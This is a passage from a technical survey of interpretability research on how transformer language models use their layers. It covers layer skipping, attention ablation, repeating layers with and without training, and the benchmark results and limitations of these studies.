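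The models read the grids as text. Mondorf and colleagues took the model's state at the end of the third example pair, when it has seen enough to infer the rule, and averaged it over eight sets of examples for the same puzzle. They then measured how often a puzzle's average state is closer to that of a puzzle with the same label than to that of one with a different label, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

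In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with the same layout are closest together. The action becomes more important deeper in the model, with its score rising from 61.6% to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39 and still at 70.5% in the last layer. At layer 39, the scores are 64.5% for the concept, 62.5% for the layout and 57.7% for the selector. The model's states therefore reflect the rule's action (what to do) much better than its selector (which objects to do it to). A linear probe might still find the selector along a direction with less variation, because distances between states depend mostly on the directions with the most variation.

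Puzzles with the same action may also look alike. Recolouring, for example, changes the colours of a grid but not its size. Mondorf and colleagues repeated the comparison using only puzzles with the same type of layout and similar visual features, such as grid size, colours and the number of cells that change. The score for the action fell considerably in early layers, but only from 73.4% to 71.6% near the peak. Visual features alone gave about 60%. The early scores therefore depend heavily on appearance, while the middle layers represent something more general about the action.

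This is one of the clearer examples of a task feature that becomes more distinct with depth, because the position in the prompt stays the same and only the layer changes. But grouping puzzles by action is not enough to apply the whole rule reliably, since Qwen3.5-27B solved 63% of the test grids but got all ten right for only 23% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also didn't intervene on the states, and they describe the link to the model's behaviour as correlational. To test this link, they suggest moving a puzzle's state towards the group for another action and checking whether the answer changes to match. If moving a state towards "remove" at layer 39 made the model delete the objects it would otherwise have recoloured, that would show that later layers can use the feature.

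## Skipping and repeating layers in newer models

If layers refine a shared representation step by step, skipping one should disrupt the later layers that depend on its output, and running some layers twice might improve the result. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the effects of skipping layers in Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion. Several later studies repeat layers instead, some without changing the model's weights and some with further training.

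### Skipping a layer at earlier tokens

Like Zhang and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the updates of later layers. They took the largest change at any token in ten GSM8K problems, rather than the average, so that a layer the model needs only occasionally would still show up. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, although it affected the model's predictions about as much.

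The model uses the state at a token to predict the next token, and it can also retrieve information from that state at later tokens through attention. To isolate the second use, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer at every token up to and including a chosen one. They ran all layers as usual at the tokens after it and measured changes only there. In the Merkel prompt, for example, one could skip layer 50 at every token up to and including "Merkel" and check whether the states at "is" change. Any change must have arrived through attention, so the test detects whether the model uses what a layer computes at later tokens.

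Layers in the second half, apart from a few at the very top, had almost no effect on later tokens. The logit lens also begins to approach the final prediction at about the depth where this effect disappears. These results are good evidence for the mid-depth division that Lad and colleagues propose. The first half builds features the model can reuse, and the second half works mostly on the current prediction.

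The results are less clear about whether the first half builds those features iteratively. Some of the disturbance may come only from giving later layers unfamiliar states, which is a problem with zero ablation in general. In a narrower test, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread. They found that strong direct dependence on earlier tokens was sparse, and the layers involved weren't always close together. This looks more like certain layers using specific earlier results than like each layer refining the previous layer's result.

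Layers also contribute less after the middle. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of a layer's update relative to the state it updates falls sharply around mid-depth, especially for attention, and recovers only in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it. An update of length 10 is 20% of the length of a state of length 50, but 5% if the state has length 200. This growth alone wouldn't explain a sudden drop. The direction of the updates also changes at the same depth, from mostly partly canceling what is in the stream, much as Patrawala and colleagues found for adjacent layers, to mostly reinforcing it.

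The pattern is weaker in the Qwen3 models, and Qwen3 32B, which has 64 layers, follows it only partly. At earlier tokens, its early layers seem to make little use of one another's outputs. Around layer 40, the model begins to combine information across tokens, and a single layer collects most of it. Late layers again have little effect on later tokens, but the features this model collects seem to come from many layers acting in parallel.

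### Harder questions and deeper models

If the model solves a problem by chaining intermediate results through its layers, a longer chain should need deeper layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised how deep the important layers lie with a depth score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the effect on later tokens of skipping layer *ℓ*. In a three-layer model, effects of 4, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.75, and effects of 2, 2 and 4 give 2.25. The researchers computed the score for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops and for competition mathematics problems of different difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with the number of hops or with difficulty.

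Csordás and colleagues also replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state that carries no specific information, to see how deep into the model that token is still needed. In a simple arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B stopped needing any of the tokens at about mid-depth. The numbers used in later steps of the calculation didn't matter into deeper layers than those used in earlier steps. They conclude that the models don't solve subproblems and then combine the results.

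That conclusion is too broad. Zahedi and colleagues changed the capital that Gemma gave by replacing the state at the city's name, so at least one model can use an intermediate result. The depth score could easily miss such a step because it averages over all layers. If an extra hop moved 5% of the total effect from layer 20 to layer 30, the score would rise by only 0.5 in an 80-layer model. With 20 questions per level, noise could hide a change that small. The model may also use a shortcut to answer some of the longer questions.

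Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, at least in the examples they inspected, so the transformer design doesn't rule this out. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic changed little.

Another of their experiments asks what a deeper model does with its additional layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers), and measured the relative error:

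$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert h_\ell^{14B} - f_{\ell m}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell^{14B} \rVert}$$

The map $f_{\ell m}$ predicts the large model's state at layer $\ell$ from the small model's state at layer $m$. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds roughly to layer 24 of 48. If the additional layers did something entirely new, the small model's states should predict their states poorly. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same computation over more, smaller steps.

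This is the best evidence in the study for gradual refinement, but it covers only one pair of models. Some of the match would exist regardless of what the middle layers did, since both models begin with token vectors and end with a prediction. As with CKA, the 14B model could also compute a new feature along a single direction without affecting the error much.

### Attention that makes a task harder

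Skipping part of a layer sometimes improves a model's answers. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images by passing visual features to a language model. They set the attention sublayer's weights to zero in one layer of the language model at a time and left the MLP in place. With LLaVA-Next, which has 32 layers, performance improved by more than 5% for at least one choice of layer on 54.1% of the tasks in MMMU, a set of exam questions with images. With Qwen-VL, the share was 75.6%.

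These shares partly reflect luck. On a task with 30 questions, two more correct answers are a gain of almost 7 percentage points, and the experimenter has 32 chances to find such a gain. Two other results are harder to explain by chance. Removing a given layer had similar effects on tasks that need similar skills, such as arithmetic and geometry. Liu and colleagues also selected the layer using a small sample of a task before evaluating the altered model, and still reported improvements, the largest being 16.6% on ScienceQA's questions about maps.

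So a layer's attention can add something that interferes with a particular task. Refinement, if it happens, doesn't improve every feature for every purpose. By contrast, zeroing even one MLP ruined the output in preliminary experiments by Liu and colleagues. This is surprising, given how well the text models in Lad and colleagues' study worked without a whole middle layer.

### Repeating layers without training

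In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, Ng (2026) describes a modified Qwen2-72B that reached first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard in mid-2024. It runs seven of its 80 layers twice, with the original weights. Ng reports in a summary, *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs* (2026), that repeating a single layer did nothing and repeating too many made the model worse. Ng concludes that pretraining creates circuits of about seven layers that work only as a whole.

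Simple repetition doesn't work everywhere. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, tried every possible block in Gemma 2 2B with a loop count of three. All of them lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. They suspected that repetition pushes the state too far from what later layers normally receive, so they averaged the results of the passes. If *x* is the state after the normal pass and *F*(*x*) the state after one more, the average is

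$$\hat{x} = \frac{x + F(x)}{2} = x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(x) - x\big)$$

The model thus takes only half of the additional step.

In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) repeated layers in models that had grown during training. Such a model starts shallow, and training periodically deepens it by copying layers in the middle. The copies then train separately. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) followed up Ng's report by repeating every contiguous block of layers in Qwen3 8B. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) used separate reasoning texts to choose nine layers of the same model, then repeated those layers and tested the model on mathematics.

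| Source | Model (layers) | Repeated block | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Qwen2-72B (80) | Seven middle layers | Six leaderboard benchmarks | Higher on all six |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26) | 10–13, averaged | GSM8K | 25.0% → 26.0% |
| Lys and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B (26) | 10–13, averaged | WinoGrande | 68.8% → 69.5% |
| Kapl and colleagues | Grown 1.7B model (24) | Four middle layers | Copying words | Up to twice the accuracy |
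| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3 8B (36) | 18–22 | Six subjects of MMLU-Pro | Higher |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3 8B (36) | Nine layers | GSM8K | 89.4% → 91.4% |
| Sukthanker and Cameron | Qwen3 8B (36) | Nine layers | MATH-500 | 76.0% → 76.6% |

The successful blocks lie at more consistent depths than the size of the gains would suggest. Sukthanker and Cameron cite another study that did no training and found the best blocks at 45–60% of the depth across nine architectures. Lad and colleagues expect feature engineering to give way to prediction at roughly this depth, so we can't tell from the location alone whether feature engineering or prediction benefits.

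Most of the gains in ordinary models are small. With plain averaging, none of Lys and colleagues' improvements exceeded the benchmark's margin of error. They had also selected layers 10–13 using WinoGrande itself. Llama 3 8B gained half a point on that test but lost half a point on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Random noise of the same size as the additional step didn't help, though, so when there is a gain, the second pass probably adds something useful. Neither of Sukthanker and Cameron's gains was statistically significant. The larger Qwen3 14B took about 1.3 times as long as the looped 8B model and scored 80.2% on MATH-500.

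Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), weakens the idea that a circuit works only as a whole. To find the best blocks to repeat in the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, Ng tested 397 candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios about people's emotions. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the emotion score by 0.095 and the arithmetic score by 0.018, on scales from 0 to 1. Repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33 raised them only slightly more, by 0.101 and 0.028. Ng still argues for a core unit at around layers 30–34, but if that unit had to run as a whole, repeating just one of its layers shouldn't give most of the benefit.

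Westerhoff and colleagues reproduced a system that decides for each question which layers to skip and which to repeat, and found that its gains came only from repairing the format of answers. With the system's original prompt, Qwen3 8B often copied the placeholder "ANSWER" instead of answering. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 22% to 34% without repeating any layers. When the prompt already fixed the format, the best single choice of layers for Qwen3 8B made little difference. It matched the unmodified model's 48.2% on the easiest problems and scored 25.3% on the second-hardest level, where the unmodified model scored 28.2%.

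Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options, Westerhoff and colleagues searched for layer choices that corrected a wrong answer. When they then shuffled the options, the altered models did worse than the unmodified one, because many of the "corrections" depended on the position of the right answer. Repeating layers 18–22 for every question makes this less likely, since the choice of layers can't depend on the answer. It could still correct a general preference for certain letters.

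### Compatible inputs and outputs

A block normally receives a state *x* from the layers before it and passes *B*(*x*) to the layers after it. When it runs twice, it has to process its own output, and the later layers have to process *B*(*B*(*x*)). Repeating a block that converts one format into another would give a wrong result, just as converting metres to feet twice gives a wrong length. But a block that moves a value halfway towards a target would still work, because the second pass brings the value closer to the target. If the target is 8 and the value starts at 0, the first pass gives 4 and the second gives 6.

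A gain from repetition therefore suggests that the block's input and output are similar enough in format for the same layers to process both. Westerhoff and colleagues found that repeating or skipping blocks that span layer 6 of Qwen3 8B ruined accuracy. The model's next-token distributions also change sharply at that layer. In Kapl and colleagues' grown models, neighbouring blocks began as copies, so each learned to work on the output of a block much like itself. These models gained far more from repetition than models trained in the ordinary way, which seldom benefited. Whether a block's input and output are compatible therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

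Ng's more general explanation is that the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B work in a format independent of language. Ng compared the model's states for a fact and a poem, each in English and Chinese. In roughly layers 10–50, states were more similar when the content matched than when the language matched. But the average similarities were close, at 0.92 and 0.88, and the comparison uses only four sentences. The separation was clearer after Ng subtracted the average of the four states, but that step exaggerates the contrast. The four remaining vectors must add up to zero, so if some pairs become more similar, others must become less similar.

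Even with compatible inputs and outputs, a second pass through a block may not refine anything. If a block adds 3 along the "German" direction every time it runs, a second pass would raise the score for "German" again. This would only amplify what the first pass added, even if "German" were the wrong answer.

A better answer also doesn't identify the feature responsible, because the second pass updates every token and can change many features at once. Suppose a model names Merkel's mother tongue correctly only after a second pass through layers 18–22. The second pass may have made the fact clearer at her name or the relation clearer at the end of the prompt. It may also have raised the score of "German" directly, or just stopped the model from writing an introductory phrase first. Biran and colleagues' back-patching narrows this down somewhat because it sends only one token's state through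 the layers again, but that state can still carry many features.

To identify the feature, one could probe for the language at Merkel's name after each pass. If the language became easier to read, one could then copy only the part of the state that encodes it from the two-pass run into the ordinary run. If the answer changed to "German", that would show that the change at the name was enough to produce it. Lys and colleagues plotted how one input's states moved with and without repetition, and found a small shift that carried through to the output. The plot shows how far the state moved, but not whether the model's representation of an entity or a task improved.

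### Looping with training

When a model is trained with a loop, its weights can adapt to the repetition, which gives repetition a better chance to help. But any improvement is weaker evidence about the original model, because the layers may have learned to do something on the second pass that they didn't do before.

Kapl and colleagues repeated layers 8–11 of their 24-layer models during the last part of pretraining, which contained more mathematics. The ordinary model scored 12.6% on GSM8K with the loop and 10.6% after the same training without it, while the grown model scored 17.4% with the loop and 13.3% without it. The comparison controls for the training data, but not for the extra compute used to run 28 layers instead of 24.

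Sukthanker and Cameron control for both. They first compare a looped model with one that received the same training without the loop. Running *m* of a model's *N* layers twice takes about $(N+m)/N$ times as much computation per token, so they also compare the looped model with the best way of using the same computation without a loop, such as letting the unlooped model write longer answers. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for Qwen3.5 models after a short fine-tuning on 100 million tokens.

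| Model | Layer passes | Twin → looped | Best unlooped use of the computation → looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 24 → 30 | 44.2% → 48.3% | 45.1% → 48.0% |
| 4B | 32 → 40 | 82.7% → 82.3% | 83.4% → 82.5% |
| 9B | 32 → 40 | 86.5% → 85.9% | 86.4% → 85.9% |

Only the 0.8B model beats both baselines. Part of its gain comes from finishing answers that the twin would have left incomplete. Ending the reasoning shortly before the token limit, to leave room for an answer, raised the twin's score from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than the loop produced. When both models used this rule, the looped model still scored higher at equal computation (57.3% against 54.8%), so the loop does more than help the model finish its answers.

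The larger models had room to improve. After longer fine-tuning, the 9B model outscored the 4B model by more than 12 percentage points on two sets of AIME competition problems, while looping changed the 4B model's scores by less than one point. But the fine-tuning used at most half a billion tokens, and Sukthanker and Cameron cite successful loops that were trained on tens of billions to 7.7 trillion. When they continued pretraining through the loop, the looped models overtook their unlooped twins in predicting text after about 0.5 billion tokens, but within 5.2 billion tokens they never caught up with a twin trained with the same amount of computation. The negative results at 4B and 9B are therefore weak evidence about whether the middle layers already refine features. They show that an additional pass isn't worth the extra computation after this little training.

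The difference between two kinds of work is clearer in models trained with loops from the start. Kapl and colleagues trained models of the same width with different numbers of layers and passes through those layers. They then tested the models on factual questions without supporting text, and on simple tasks such as copying words or working out *c* from "a=3, b=8, c=a".

| Layers in the model | Passes | Factual questions (F1 score) | Simple reasoning tasks (accuracy) |
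|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10.4 | 16.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 15.1 | 33.8% |
| 12 | 1 | 17.3 | 35.4% |
| 12 | 2 | 15.3 | 41.2% |
| 24 | 1 | 18.6 | 34.6% |

A model that runs four layers six times nearly matches one with 24 different layers on the reasoning tasks, but not on the factual questions. With 12 layers, a second pass improves reasoning but worsens factual recall. Repeating the same operation seems to suit following a chain of assignments, whereas recalling facts about many entities benefits from layers with their own weights.

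Swapping middle layers also harmed the six-pass model much more than it harmed the ordinary 24-layer model, even though the six-pass model repeats its computation by design. The mild effect of swaps in ordinary models is therefore not reliable evidence that they repeat the same step.
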